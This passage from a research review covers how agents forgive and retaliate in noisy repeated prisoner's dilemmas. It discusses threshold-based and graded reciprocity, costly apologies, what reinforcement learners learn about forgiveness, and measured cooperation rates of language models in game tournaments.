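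The longer the players defect together, the more rounds the partner must cooperate alone before the agent cooperates again. Each round of mutual defection earns the agent 1 point, while the threshold rises by 2.85. After 20 such rounds, the partner has to cooperate for 19 rounds, earning nothing, while the agent keeps defecting. In this game, mutual defection can't close the gap between the agent's score and the threshold, so the agent never returns to cooperation unless the partner cooperates first.

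This can trap two CCC agents in mutual defection. If both are below their thresholds, both defect and fall further behind with every round. Peysakhovich and Lerer's proof that CCC reaches cooperation assumes a partner that always cooperates, so it does not rule out this deadlock. The slack gives some protection, because each round of mutual cooperation puts an agent another 0.15 points above its threshold. After a long cooperative spell, one agent can absorb the other's punishment without retaliating. That may be why CCC agents did well with copies of themselves in Fishery and Pong. By the same reasoning, a run of bad luck is most dangerous early in the game.

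### Separate thresholds for starting and stopping

A CCC agent with a single threshold may switch between cooperating and defecting at almost every step when its total is close to the threshold. This does no harm in the prisoner's dilemma, where a single move counts as cooperation, but it can be disastrous when cooperation takes several steps. Peysakhovich and Lerer give the example of a room where agents cooperate by walking to the left side and defect by walking to the right. An agent that keeps switching stays in the middle and earns nothing.

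They therefore describe a modified CCC with two thresholds. The agent starts to punish when its average reward falls below

(1 − α_D) × (its average with a cooperator) + α_D × (its average with a defector).

The agent stops punishing when its average rises above a second threshold. This threshold is higher than the first because it uses a smaller slack, α_C, in place of α_D. A thermostat works similarly when it turns the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20.

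With payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0, a slack of 0.1 for starting punishment and 0.05 for stopping it puts the thresholds at 2.7 and 2.85 per round. In total reward, the thresholds are 15 points apart after 100 rounds and 150 points apart after 1,000. This widening gap makes the agent switch less and less often, which gives each policy time to work, but it also makes punishment last longer. A partner that has just triggered a punishment must cooperate while the agent defects for 7 rounds after 100 rounds of play, and for 70 after 1,000. An innocent partner punished by mistake late in a game would have to do the same. Peysakhovich and Lerer expect the ordinary version with one threshold to work in games like Pong and Coins. They propose the modification as a way to prove the result under weaker assumptions and do not test it.

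### Responding by degrees

An agent that can cooperate partially does not need a separate punishment phase. The agent in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* mixes its cooperative and defecting policies. With a cooperation degree of 0.7, it chooses each action with 0.7 times the probability under the cooperative policy plus 0.3 times the probability under the defecting policy. It adjusts its degree in three steps:

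1. A neural network estimates the partner's degree from recent states of the game.
2. The agent moves its own degree part or all of the way towards this estimate. A slower adjustment makes it less sensitive to a single bad estimate.
3. It adds a small bonus, so that it is slightly more cooperative than its partner.

The bonus lets two such agents escape mutual defection. If each copies the other's latest degree and adds 0.05, two agents that start at 0 reach full cooperation after 20 updates. The bonus also makes the effect of a mistake fade. If A misreads a fully cooperative partner as 0.7, A plays 0.75, B answers with 0.80, A with 0.85, and so on until both are back at 1. Without the bonus, the drop to 0.7 would pass back and forth forever, as a defection does between two tit-for-tat players.

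A network that underestimates the partner's degree by more than the bonus each time would reverse the process, and two agents would gradually lower their degrees until both defect. A partner can also exploit the bonus by staying at 0.95 while the agent cooperates fully. In the prisoner's dilemma, the partner would then earn 3.10 per round and the agent 2.85. A partner that always defects gains little, because the agent's degree falls to 0.05.

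The tests used two games. In the Apple-Pear game, each player prefers one of two fruits and cooperates by leaving the other fruit alone. In Fruit Gathering, players collect apples and can temporarily remove each other from the game with a beam. Two copies of the agent reached full cooperation in both games from every combination of starting policies, even when both began by defecting. This took only a few episodes in Apple-Pear but longer in Fruit Gathering, where the main sign of cooperation is that a player has stopped firing its beam.

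The agent also faced a partner that switched between full cooperation and full defection, every 110 episodes in Apple-Pear and every 300 steps in Fruit Gathering. It met two modest standards: it earned more than it would have by always cooperating, and the players' joint reward was higher than if it had always defected. Its estimates became less accurate when the partner switched more often, because the partner might change again before the agent had recognised the previous change.

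### Apologies that cost something

Players can also repair cooperation by apologising explicitly. Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues (2015), in *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements*, modelled this in a population of 100 players whose moves sometimes went wrong. Before a game of about ten rounds, two players could agree to cooperate throughout. Each time a player cooperated, they lost 1 point and their partner gained 2. A player who defected had to give their partner 4 points in compensation, and the agreement ended. Without apologies, the most successful players kept their agreements but defected for the rest of the game once an agreement ended.

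The researchers then allowed a player who had defected to continue the agreement by paying a smaller sum as an apology. Players who cooperated, apologised for accidents and accepted equivalent apologies did best when the apology cost more than cooperating but less than the compensation of 4. When errors affected 10% of moves, these players remained the most common type until an apology cost about 7 points. Above that cost, players who ended the agreement and retaliated did better.

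When players lost less than 1 point by apologising, fake partners took over. They defected in every round and apologised each time, which lost them fewer points than cooperating. The population then cooperated less than if apologies had been impossible. Apologies that lost players no points made little difference, as they amounted to forgiveness without any apology. When players could choose how large an apology to offer and to demand, those who demanded more than they would offer also undermined cooperation.

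Under the standard payoffs, defecting on a cooperator gains 2 points, so an apology has to transfer more than 2. With a transfer of 2.5, both players earn 2.5 in the round of the accident. The pair loses 1 point, compared with 2 for two contrite players. A player who defects and apologises in every round earns less than the 3 points per round it would get from cooperating.

Like contrition, a payment of this kind suits execution errors but not false alarms. If a player paid whenever its partner accused it, the partner could profit from false accusations. Players also need a reason to pay. *Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals* reports that apologies, especially costly ones, are uncommon between players who have made no prior commitment. According to *When It's Good to Feel Bad*, an apology can end mutual retaliation if it is costly, impossible to fake, or some combination of the two.

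### Excuses that cost nothing

People use free messages to repair cooperation, with mixed success. Arechar and colleagues ran a noisy game with 312 participants in which the computer reversed one move in eight, and only some sessions allowed messages. In those sessions, a player whose cooperative move had been reversed could tell their partner so, but a player who had defected on purpose could make the same claim.

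| | Benefit 1.5 times the cost | Benefit twice the cost |
|---|---|---|
| **First-round cooperation without messages** | 39% | 47% |
| **First-round cooperation with messages** | 28% | 60% |
| **Share of "I chose to cooperate" excuses that were true** | 8% | 24% |
| **Forgiven, if the partner had cooperated the round before** | 31% | 52% |
| **Forgiven, if the partner had made the same excuse the round before** | 7% | 16% |

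In the last three rows, the partner defected but claimed to have chosen cooperation. Most of these claims were false, even with the higher benefit. Participants still gave them some weight. With the higher benefit, they forgave 52% of such defections after a round of cooperation, but only 29% when the partner admitted defecting on purpose. They rarely accepted the excuse twice in a row, which limited what a liar could gain.

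With the lower benefit, constantly defecting while always claiming to cooperate still earned the most points of any strategy the researchers identified. Participants whose play best matched this strategy earned 0.39 points per round, while honest constant defectors earned 0.26. With the higher benefit, the liars earned about as much as the most successful cooperators, though few people tried lying this way. Arechar and colleagues suggest that people may be averse to lying. A program trained only to maximise its reward would have no such aversion, so human experiments may overstate how well free messages would work between learning agents.

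Some early evidence on apologies between artificial agents comes from large language models. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) told two copies of the same model how a round of the prisoner's dilemma had ended and let each decide whether to apologise. They then showed each copy the other's message and asked for its next move. Mistral Large 3 apologised after its partner had exploited it, then continued to defect even when the partner cooperated. Claude Opus 4.8 apologised even after mutual cooperation.

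In a second experiment, the models could offer to take on some of their partner's penalty when they apologised. After one model had defected on the other, apologies with compensation were followed by mutual cooperation for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not for Claude Opus 4.8 or Mistral Large 3. The compensation changed only the penalties the models saw before their final choice, and there were no further rounds, so the experiment cannot show whether apologies with compensation would restore cooperation over a longer game.

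## What agents learn about forgiveness by themselves

People designed most of the forgiving rules described so far. A learning agent starts without such a rule and shifts towards whatever behaviour earns it more. Some learners become forgiving reciprocators, but many stop cooperating altogether. The outcome depends largely on which partners they have during training and which strategies they can represent.

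### Why selfish learners stop forgiving

In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of agents that could respond to the outcome of the previous round. Each agent followed its own policy gradient, repeatedly adjusting its probabilities of cooperating in the direction that raised its own expected reward fastest. The agents could have learned tit-for-tat, but they ended up defecting. They learned to cooperate when each also accounted for how its partner would learn. Wolfe and Plotkin cite this result as a sign of how hard cooperation is without such foresight, and their model helps explain it.

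In the model, an agent cooperates with probability p after its partner cooperates and with probability q after its partner defects, so q is its forgiveness rate. Its reciprocity is r = p − q, which is 1 for tit-for-tat and 0 for a player that always cooperates or always defects.

In the simplified game with cost c and benefit b, each extra cooperation lowers an agent's payoff by c and returns br, where r is its partner's reciprocity. A selfish learner therefore becomes more cooperative when r is above c/b and less cooperative when it is below. With b = 2 and c = 1, a partner that cooperates 90% of the time after a cooperation and 20% after a defection has r = 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, so the agent gets back 1.4 for each point it gives up. If the partner's probabilities are 60% and 30%, the agent gets back only 0.6. The same incentive limits how forgiving generous tit-for-tat can safely be.

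The gradient also determines which of the agent's habits changes first. Wolfe and Plotkin's formulas can be rearranged to show that, apart from a positive factor common to both,

push on p = (br − c) × (how often the partner cooperates)

push on q = (br − c) × (how often the partner defects).

An agent surrounded by defectors seldom responds to cooperation, so its p hardly changes while its q falls quickly. If the others defect 99.9% of the time, q falls 999 times as fast as p. Selfish learners in a hostile population therefore lose their forgiveness long before their willingness to return cooperation.

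### Learning at different speeds

Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 agents that started with random values of p and q. At each step, every agent played all the others and moved along the gradient of its average payoff. The benefit of cooperation was twice its cost. Both p and q stayed between 0.1% and 99.9%, which has the same effect as a small rate of execution error. The two main simulations differed only in the learning rate, which sets how far an agent moves at each step.

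| | Equal learning rates | Varied learning rates |
|---|---|---|
| **Learning rate** | 0.2 for every agent | Random, between 0.01 and 0.39 |
| **Steps simulated** | 15,000 | 25,000 |
| **Values of p once nobody forgives** | Higher average, lower maximum | Lower average, higher maximum |
| **Final strategy** | Always defect | Close to generous tit-for-tat, with q near 50% |

Both populations began by losing their forgiveness. Only about one in eight random strategies has a reciprocity above the threshold of one half, so at first every agent gained by lowering both p and q. The fast learners soon defected almost all the time. The slow learners had barely changed their strategies by then, and in a population of defectors they lost their forgiveness but kept a high p.

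A few such agents can turn the population back towards cooperation. When nobody forgives, two agents with a reciprocity of 0.95 keep cooperating for a long time once they start, so each gains a lot by becoming slightly more reciprocal. Each pushes the other towards cooperation about 180 times as strongly as a single constant defector pushes it away. With equal learning rates, too few agents still had a high p by this stage for this to happen.

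Wolfe and Plotkin confirmed this by switching the learning rates at the point where forgiveness had disappeared. A population that had learned at varied rates still became cooperative when all its members switched to the same low rate, and one that had learned at a single rate still ended in defection when its members switched to varied rates. The outcome depended on how many agents were still willing to return cooperation.

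In the cooperative population, forgiveness returned after about 4,500 steps. By step 5,800, every agent had the highest possible p, and the average q was 41%. It then approached 50%, the highest safe forgiveness rate for this game and far more than such rare errors require. The agents keep becoming more forgiving because cooperating more raises their own payoff as long as their partners' reciprocity is above the threshold. They stop only when a partner no longer gains by cooperating.

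Wolfe and Plotkin took populations at that limit and raised every agent's q by one part in a million. Populations whose agents had equal learning rates fell back to constant defection, while those with varied rates recovered. The same happened in all 500 random disturbances of each kind of population.

Varied learning rates did not always produce cooperation. No amount of variation worked at some ratios of benefit to cost, and results were mixed in populations of only ten. Random noise in the learning steps had a similar effect to varied rates in a large population, but two noisy learners on their own still ended up defecting. This matters for deep agents because researchers often train them in pairs. Wolfe and Plotkin's agents also have exact information about which change would raise their payoff against the whole population, whereas a deep agent has to estimate this from a limited number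 of games.

### Q-learners and win-stay lose-shift

The agents in that model ignore their own last move, so they could not have learned win-stay lose-shift, but Q-learners with a one-round memory can. A Q-learner estimates the Q value of each action after each outcome and normally picks the action with the higher estimate. It therefore has one preferred action in each situation, so it can't learn to forgive a third of defections at random.

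Barfuss and Meylahn (2022), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, studied pairs of reinforcement learners. Only three strategies are stable when both players use them and rarely explore: always defect, a version of grim trigger that cooperates only after mutual cooperation, and win-stay lose-shift. Tit-for-tat is not stable. Of the three, only win-stay lose-shift keeps players cooperating despite occasional mistakes.

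Barfuss and Meylahn then asked how often learners would reach it:

- If each agent knew its partner's strategy exactly and switched at once to the best reply, at most 1.6% of starting points led to win-stay lose-shift.
- If the agents still had perfect information but changed their estimates gradually, the share rose to 40–50%.
- If they learned from a limited sample of rounds, so that luck affected their estimates, it rose above 80%.

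So imperfect information helped. Barfuss and Meylahn suggest that win-stay lose-shift is harder to leave by chance than the other two strategies, so random fluctuations gradually move pairs towards it. This took about a million rounds for agents that updated after every round and about 100,000 for those that learned from batches of a few thousand. Barfuss and Meylahn think that a well-known 1996 experiment found little cooperation between Q-learners partly because it ended too soon.

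These results depend on a smaller temptation to defect than in the standard game. On a scale where mutual cooperation earns 3 and mutual defection earns 1, Barfuss and Meylahn's players earned 4 or 3.5 for defecting on a cooperator. With the standard payoff of 5, win-stay lose-shift is not stable at any δ below 1.

Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, proved that a Q-learner playing a copy of itself can get from constant defection to win-stay lose-shift. The agent has to start with optimistic estimates of what cooperation is worth. For example, suppose the payoffs are 4, 3, 1, 0, δ is 0.6 and the agent does not explore:

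1. After mutual defection, the agent values defecting at 5 and cooperating at 4, so both copies defect. Each round of mutual defection lowers the first estimate towards its true value of 2.5.
2. When that estimate falls below 4, both copies try cooperating.
3. After mutual cooperation, the agent values defecting at 7 and cooperating at 6, so both copies defect again. They now alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and the estimate of 7 falls towards 4.4.
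4. When it drops below 6, both copies start cooperating after mutual cooperation too, and they continue from then on.

The two copies always make the same move here, so they never find out what happens when one cooperates and the other defects. Their final rule is to defect in that case, but only because they began by defecting in every situation. They have therefore learned to return to cooperation, but not to punish. Bertrand and colleagues extend the proof to agents that explore a little, but it still requires exploratory moves to be rare.

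The proof also relies on both players using the same estimates, which makes them switch at the same moment. Two separate learners lack this coordination, but Bertrand and colleagues note that such learners still cooperate most of the time in simulations. A deep Q-network that played against itself also learned win-stay lose-shift after about 6,000 training steps.

### Strategies learned in other repeated games

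In *Algorithmic Cooperation*, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2024) compared Q-learners with people in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. They varied the reward for cooperating, the discount factor and how many rounds the learners could remember, and ran each combination 1,000 times. Like people, the learners cooperated more when the reward for cooperating was higher or future rewards counted for more. But average cooperation never exceeded 60% for any combination of reward and discount factor, even in games where cooperation was easy to sustain.

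When people cooperate, they mostly use tit-for-tat and grim trigger. The learners often used tit-for-tat too, but they hardly ever used grim trigger and frequently used win-stay lose-shift. Other learners cooperated only if both players had defected in the previous round. This rule is the halfway stage in Bertrand and colleagues' proof, so some pairs may have got stuck there. Two players who follow it alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, which would earn each of them an average of 2 points per round with the standard payoffs.

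Learners that remembered two rounds cooperated about 3 percentage points less than those that remembered one, and learners that remembered three cooperated about 7 points less. Remembering more rounds would allow a two-round punishment, which would make win-stay lose-shift safer against defectors, but most learned strategies used only the last round.

Kasberger and colleagues measured cooperation after training had ended, when the agents no longer explored and made no errors. Two tit-for-tat players can cooperate perfectly under those conditions. The high share of tit-for-tat is therefore no evidence that the learners could have recovered from an error.

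Pricing algorithms provide better evidence of recovery. Calvano and colleagues (2020) and Klein (2021) simulated markets in which Q-learners set prices. According to Kasberger and colleagues' summary, the algorithms often learned to keep prices high. If one firm departed from the usual price, average prices dropped and then gradually rose again. The average can rise gradually even if individual pairs return to high prices abruptly. Nobody had programmed this temporary punishment, which resembles the price wars that Green and Porter described for cartels. When the algorithms forgive each other, customers go back to paying high prices.

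### Exploration looks like defection

Learning agents need to explore, which means sometimes choosing an action they don't currently rate as best. A partner can't tell an exploratory defection from a deliberate one. If an agent chooses at random in 10% of rounds, half of those choices will match what it would have done anyway, so its effective error rate is 5%. Other agents always pick the less preferred action when they explore, so their error rate equals their exploration rate.

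Exploration weakens the incentive to cooperate because it makes the partner's responses less reliable. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0.6, Barfuss and Meylahn's formula gives the following limits for win-stay lose-shift.

| Rounds in which each agent chooses at random | Lowest δ at which win-stay lose-shift is stable |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.73 |
| 30% | 0.93 |
| 35% | None |

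Their simulations fit this pattern, with little cooperation when agents explored 30% of the time. But agents that explored only 3% of the time learned more slowly. Bertrand and colleagues found no cooperation when agents picked the less preferred action 20% of the time, which is equivalent to choosing at random in 40% of rounds.

Designers usually start with a lot of exploration and reduce it over time. Kasberger and colleagues' learners began by choosing entirely at random. A partner that acts randomly has a reciprocity of zero, so the best response is to defect, and agents tend to learn this first. By the time they have discovered how to cooperate, exploration has almost stopped and accidental defections are rare. An agent may therefore finish training with responses to accidents that it learned while its partner was still acting at random. Those responses will affect how it plays if its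 designers then use it somewhere with a 1% error rate.

Exploration also causes trouble for agents that punish. Suppose an amTFT agent with an alarm threshold of 5 plays the prisoner's dilemma against a learner that has settled on cooperation but still chooses at random 10% of the time. The learner defects once every 20 rounds on average, and each defection adds 2 points to its debit, so the agent will punish it about once every 60 rounds of cooperation. The learner will have difficulty linking the punishment to its defections, because most of its recent moves were cooperative.

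### Training against a varied field

Agents can also learn by playing against many fixed strategies instead of one partner that keeps changing. Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) trained strategies this way in *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Despite the title, they used evolutionary and particle swarm algorithms, which generate many candidates, keep those that score well and vary them. They then ran a tournament of 176 strategies 50,000 times, with 200-round matches, 5% execution errors and payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

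Derived Belief Strategy, the hand-designed program that treats isolated breaks in a partner's pattern as noise, came first. A small neural network and a finite-state machine, both trained with noise, took the next two places. A finite-state machine is a rule that moves between a fixed number of internal states depending on what the partner does. Harper and colleagues had also trained both designs without noise, so comparing the versions can show what training with noise changed.

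| Strategy | Average score, no errors | Average score, 5% errors |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, trained without noise | 2.91 | 2.41 |
| Neural network, trained with noise | 2.86 | 2.53 |
| Finite-state machine, trained without noise | 2.95 | 2.38 |
| Finite-state machine, trained with noise | 2.92 | 2.52 |
| Derived Belief Strategy | 2.86 | 2.57 |

Training with noise raised scores by 0.12–0.14 points per round when there were errors and lowered them by 0.03–0.05 when there were none, so it is worthwhile for any agent likely to encounter errors.

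Training with noise didn't work equally well for every design. One noise-trained strategy, which looked up its next move from the last two rounds and the partner's first two moves, came only 11th. Harper and colleagues suggest that two rounds are too few to distinguish a probing defection from an apology or a retaliation. The neural network also received each player's total cooperations and defections, so its response to a defection could depend on the partner's whole record, much as it does under Hutter's rule.

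One of the simpler strategies shows what training without noise can teach. It remembers only the last round and cooperates with these probabilities:

| Last round | Probability of cooperating |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 100% |
| It cooperated and the partner defected | 52% |
| It defected and the partner cooperated | 0% |
| Both defected | 12% |

This strategy forgives about half of the defections it suffers while cooperating, so the search found a kind of generosity. But it never stops defecting on a partner that keeps cooperating. If one of two copies defects by mistake, it goes on defecting until the other retaliates, and both then have to happen to return to cooperation in the same round. Recovery takes about 100 rounds on average if neither makes another mistake, compared with 3 for two generous tit-for-tat players. The strategy scored well against a mixed field, where a copy of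 itself was only one of many opponents.

In a later tournament, Knight and colleagues combined the modern strategies with those from Axelrod's second tournament, 272 in total. Without noise, a trained strategy still won, but Omega tit-for-tat, a hand-designed rule meant to cope with noise, rose from 12th to 3rd when the old entries were added. With noise, the best of the old entries came 5th at a 1% error rate and 3rd at 5%, ahead of nearly all the trained strategies. Harper and colleagues had already found that Derived Belief Strategy does not win at 1% noise with its default settings. The best way to forgive therefore depends on both the opponents and the error rate, and a strategy trained for one combination may do worse in another.

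### Teaching a partner that is still learning

A reciprocal agent can also change what its partner learns, but forgiveness weakens the partner's incentive to cooperate. With b = 2 and c = 1, a learner gains 1 point for each extra cooperation with a tit-for-tat player, half a point if that player forgives 25% of defections, and nothing if it forgives 50%. Wolfe and Plotkin's threshold is 50% in this case, the highest rate at which an established cooperator has no reason to defect, but a defecting learner then has no reason to start cooperating either. To teach cooperation, an agent should forgive less often than the threshold allows, at least until its partner cooperates.

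Lerer and Peysakhovich tested amTFT as a teacher by pairing it with a new agent that was learning to maximise its own reward. The agent learned to cooperate with amTFT, whereas agents paired with an unconditional cooperator learned to exploit it. This fits the results of their Coins tournament, where agents gained by defecting against an unconditional cooperator but not against amTFT.

Morri and colleagues used Reciprocal Q-Augmentation in two ways. In one, they trained the agent's cooperative and defecting policies beforehand and kept them fixed. In the other, the agent learned both policies while its partner, a standard PPO learner, was learning too. The table shows the two players' combined reward at the end of training.

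| Game | Best possible | Two PPO learners | PPO with a fixed teacher | PPO with a teacher that is also learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 6 | 2 | 5.99 | 5.99 |
| Stag Hunt | 8 | 4 | 8.00 | 7.98 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 20 | 14 | 19.3 | 16.8 |

In the Traveler's Dilemma, each player names a number from 2 to 10, and whoever names the lower number gains a small bonus at the other's expense. The players do best together if both name 10, but each has a reason to go slightly lower. Teaching was less successful in this game when the teacher was also learning, probably because small reductions are harder to recognise and punish than outright defection.

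In the apple-growing game CleanUp-Lite, teaching by punishment did no better than plain cooperation. The PPO learner cleaned more of the river when its partner punished it, removing about 189 pieces of dirt compared with 160, but it collected fewer apples, about 80 compared with 100. These differences are small relative to the variation between runs. Morri and colleagues conclude that punishing defection helps less when the main difficulty is coordinating who does what.

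Morri and colleagues did not add random errors to any of these games, so it is unclear how well the lessons would hold with errors. An undeserved punishment could harm a learner more than a fixed partner, because the learner may change its policy in response. If undeserved punishments are common, cooperating does little to prevent punishment, which makes the teacher seem less reciprocal to the learner.

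Agents that deliberately shape how their partners learn, like those of Foerster and colleagues, face the same risk. An accidental defection affects both the partner's next move and its next policy update, which the agent is trying to predict. No published test seems to measure how these agents perform as the error rate rises.

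## Forgiveness and retaliation in language-model players

Developers train a large language model to predict text and then fine-tune it to be a useful assistant, instead of training it on the payoffs of a game. The model can play a repeated dilemma without practicing it, and its training text probably includes decades of writing about tit-for-tat. Its weights normally stay fixed during a match, so it adapts to its partner only through the record of earlier rounds in its prompt.

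### Choosing moves and writing programs

Most researchers ask the model for one move at a time, giving it the payoffs and the earlier rounds in each prompt. Others ask the model to write its whole strategy in advance as a program, which then plays every round. Willis, Zhao and colleagues prefer programs in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) because people can inspect them before use and reuse them in any number of games. Models that choose each move can also misread the earlier rounds, sometimes failing even to notice that a partner is copying them.

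With either method, researchers can measure how a player responds to a deliberate defection, how it responds when it knows that some defections are accidents, and whether it cooperates again after punishing. Most studies of language models measure only responses to deliberate defections.

### GPT-4 and a partner that defected once

In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025, first circulated in 2023), Akata, Schulz and colleagues paired OpenAI's GPT-4 with a simple program that defected in the first of ten rounds and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 never cooperated again after the defection. Changing the labels, the order of the options or the cover story made little difference.

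When GPT-4 kept defecting after its partner defected once, it may have been exploiting a harmless partner rather than punishing it. The partner was a program that defected in round 1 and then cooperated for nine rounds whatever GPT-4 did. Defecting against it earned 10 points a round and cooperating earned 8, so GPT-4 earned 90 points over those nine rounds instead of 72. GPT-4 also defected in every round when Akata and colleagues told it in advance that its partner would defect once and then cooperate.

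Other early results varied. In *GPT in Game Theory Experiments* (2023), GPT-4 cooperated only about 2% of the time after a partner had exploited it, even when instructed to care about fairness. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) found that Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people do.

### How often newer models forgive

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven tournaments with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, in which models chose each move. The table shows how often three models cooperated after different outcomes in two tournaments where each match had a 10% chance of ending after every round. The players in one tournament were mostly standard strategies, such as tit-for-tat and grim trigger, and those in the other were mostly language models.

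| Model | Field | After its partner exploited it | After it exploited its partner | After mutual defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Standard strategies | 16% | 33% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Standard strategies | 3% | 20% | 8% |
| GPT-4o mini | Language models | 47% | 32% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Language models | 9% | 16% | 15% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Language models | 63% | 65% | 40% |

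Claude 3 Haiku forgave most often and Gemini 2.5 Flash least often. But GPT-4o mini forgave three times as often against one field of opponents as against the other, so these rates depend on the opponents as well as the model. A constant defector, for example, defects many times and gives the model no reason to forgive.

In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) entered language models in a tournament with 240 established strategies. They measured forgiveness rate, but mostly report scores and adaptation. When a partner changed strategy mid-game, the best model took 3.7 rounds to adapt and people took 5.4. But only ten people took part, and elsewhere in the paper they state that the models adapted more slowly than people.

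*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models from seven developers. In the prisoner's dilemma and similar games, overall cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the players knew this.

| Model | Cooperation after the partner cooperated | Cooperation after the partner defected |
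|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 10.5% | 2.8% |

Affonso calls the Gemini 3 models grudge-holders and most Anthropic models strict reciprocators, and argues that the strict reciprocators avoid getting stuck in mutual defection because they forgive 4–9% of defections. That is too little forgiveness to help much in ten rounds, since a feud between two players who forgive 4.5% of defections and otherwise play tit-for-tat lasts about 22 rounds on average. The categories are also imprecise, since GPT-4.1 counts as a strict reciprocator although it forgave less often than Gemini 3 Pro.

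Cooperation changed sharply between model generations. It fell from 50.3% with GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% with GPT-5 Mini, but rose from 8.3% with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% with Gemini 3 Flash. These figures are therefore a poor guide to later models. The comparison between small and large models is also uneven, because the small models played both each other and fixed strategies, while the largest played only fixed strategies, once per combination.

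### When some defections are accidents

When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it started cooperating again after a defection, as people often do in noisy games. But the test changed only the wording of the prompt, so it does not show whether GPT-4 would adjust its forgiveness to the actual error rate.

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each model wrote 25 strategies in plain English for each attitude and style of prompt, and GPT-4o turned them into Python programs. The programs played each other in matches of 1,000 rounds. In some matches, the software introduced execution errors by flipping each player's move with a probability of 10%.

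The prompts came in three styles. The plain version described the game and asked for a strategy. The second also asked the model to criticise and revise its answer. The third asked for a strategy in a realistic scenario, such as a trade negotiation, before introducing the game. The table gives average points per round against a cooperative strategy.

| Model and prompt | Cooperative strategy, no errors | Cooperative strategy, 10% errors | Aggressive strategy, no errors | Aggressive strategy, 10% errors |
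|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain | 3.00 | 2.62 | 2.09 | 2.17 |
| GPT-4o, self-criticism | 2.99 | 2.61 | 2.57 | 2.47 |
| GPT-4o, scenario | 2.82 | 2.74 | 2.29 | 2.53 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, plain | 2.99 | 2.07 | 1.42 | 1.45 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, self-criticism | 2.86 | 2.05 | 2.18 | 2.02 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scenario | 2.64 | 2.51 | 2.24 | 2.42 |

For comparison, at a 10% error rate two unconditional cooperators earn 2.89 each, two generous tit-for-tat players with q = 1/3 earn 2.74, and two ordinary tit-for-tat players earn 2.25. GPT-4o's cooperative programs were therefore fairly good at recovering from errors. With the plain prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cooperative programs did worse than tit-for-tat.

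One possible reason is that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's programs often compared the two players' total scores before choosing a move. When two players always mean to cooperate, each round in which only one defects by accident changes the difference between their totals by 5 points. After 1,000 rounds, that difference has a standard deviation of about 67 points. A program that retaliates when it falls behind would then punish its partner for bad luck, much as an agent that keeps a running debit eventually raises a false alarm. Willis and colleagues did not test this explanation.

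Errors also changed which strategy did best against an aggressive opponent. With GPT-4o's plain prompt and no errors, an aggressive strategy earned 1.81 against an aggressive opponent, while a cooperative strategy earned 1.55. With errors, the aggressive strategy earned 1.52 and the cooperative one 1.69. The same reversal occurred with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by a smaller margin. With errors, aggression was never the best choice against any type of opponent, for either model or any prompt.

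Aggressive players nevertheless took over simulated populations more often when there were errors. Willis and colleagues started with four players of each attitude and let the more successful attitudes spread until only one was left, repeating this 100 times for each condition. With the self-criticism prompt, the share of runs in which aggressive players took over rose from 19% without errors to 28% with them for GPT-4o, and from 16% to 37% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

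Willis and colleagues suggest that errors hide aggression by making it harder to tell whether a defection was deliberate. A simpler explanation is that errors made the payoffs more equal. If all three attitudes earned the same, each would take over in a third of runs by chance, and with errors the results mostly moved towards that figure. When aggressive players started with eight of the twelve places, the results mostly moved towards two thirds, which is again the share expected by chance.

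The 2026 follow-up tested newer models in group dilemmas without added errors. In larger groups, selfish strategies took over and the players earned little. Players saw only how many others had cooperated, which makes it hard to punish a particular defector.

The 2025 payoffs combine everything a program does after an error, so they can't show how often it forgave an accidental defection. Other studies use "noise" to mean something else. In one tournament, Payne and Alloui-Cros kept adding a player that moved at random, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's forgiveness rate rose from 3% to 11%. But a random player differs from a cooperator who makes mistakes, and the best response to it is to defect every time. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) used 5% noise to test the classifiers that identify a model's strategy, not the model's ability to forgive.

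### Returning to cooperation

Payne and Alloui-Cros's rates give an estimate of how quickly two copies of a model would recover from a slip. With the rates from the field of language models, a slip would disturb cooperation for about 3 rounds between two copies of Claude 3 Haiku, 12 between copies of GPT-4o mini and 49 between copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The matches averaged only nine or ten rounds. The estimates assume that each copy responds only to the last round and treats the other like an average opponent, so a direct test could give different results.

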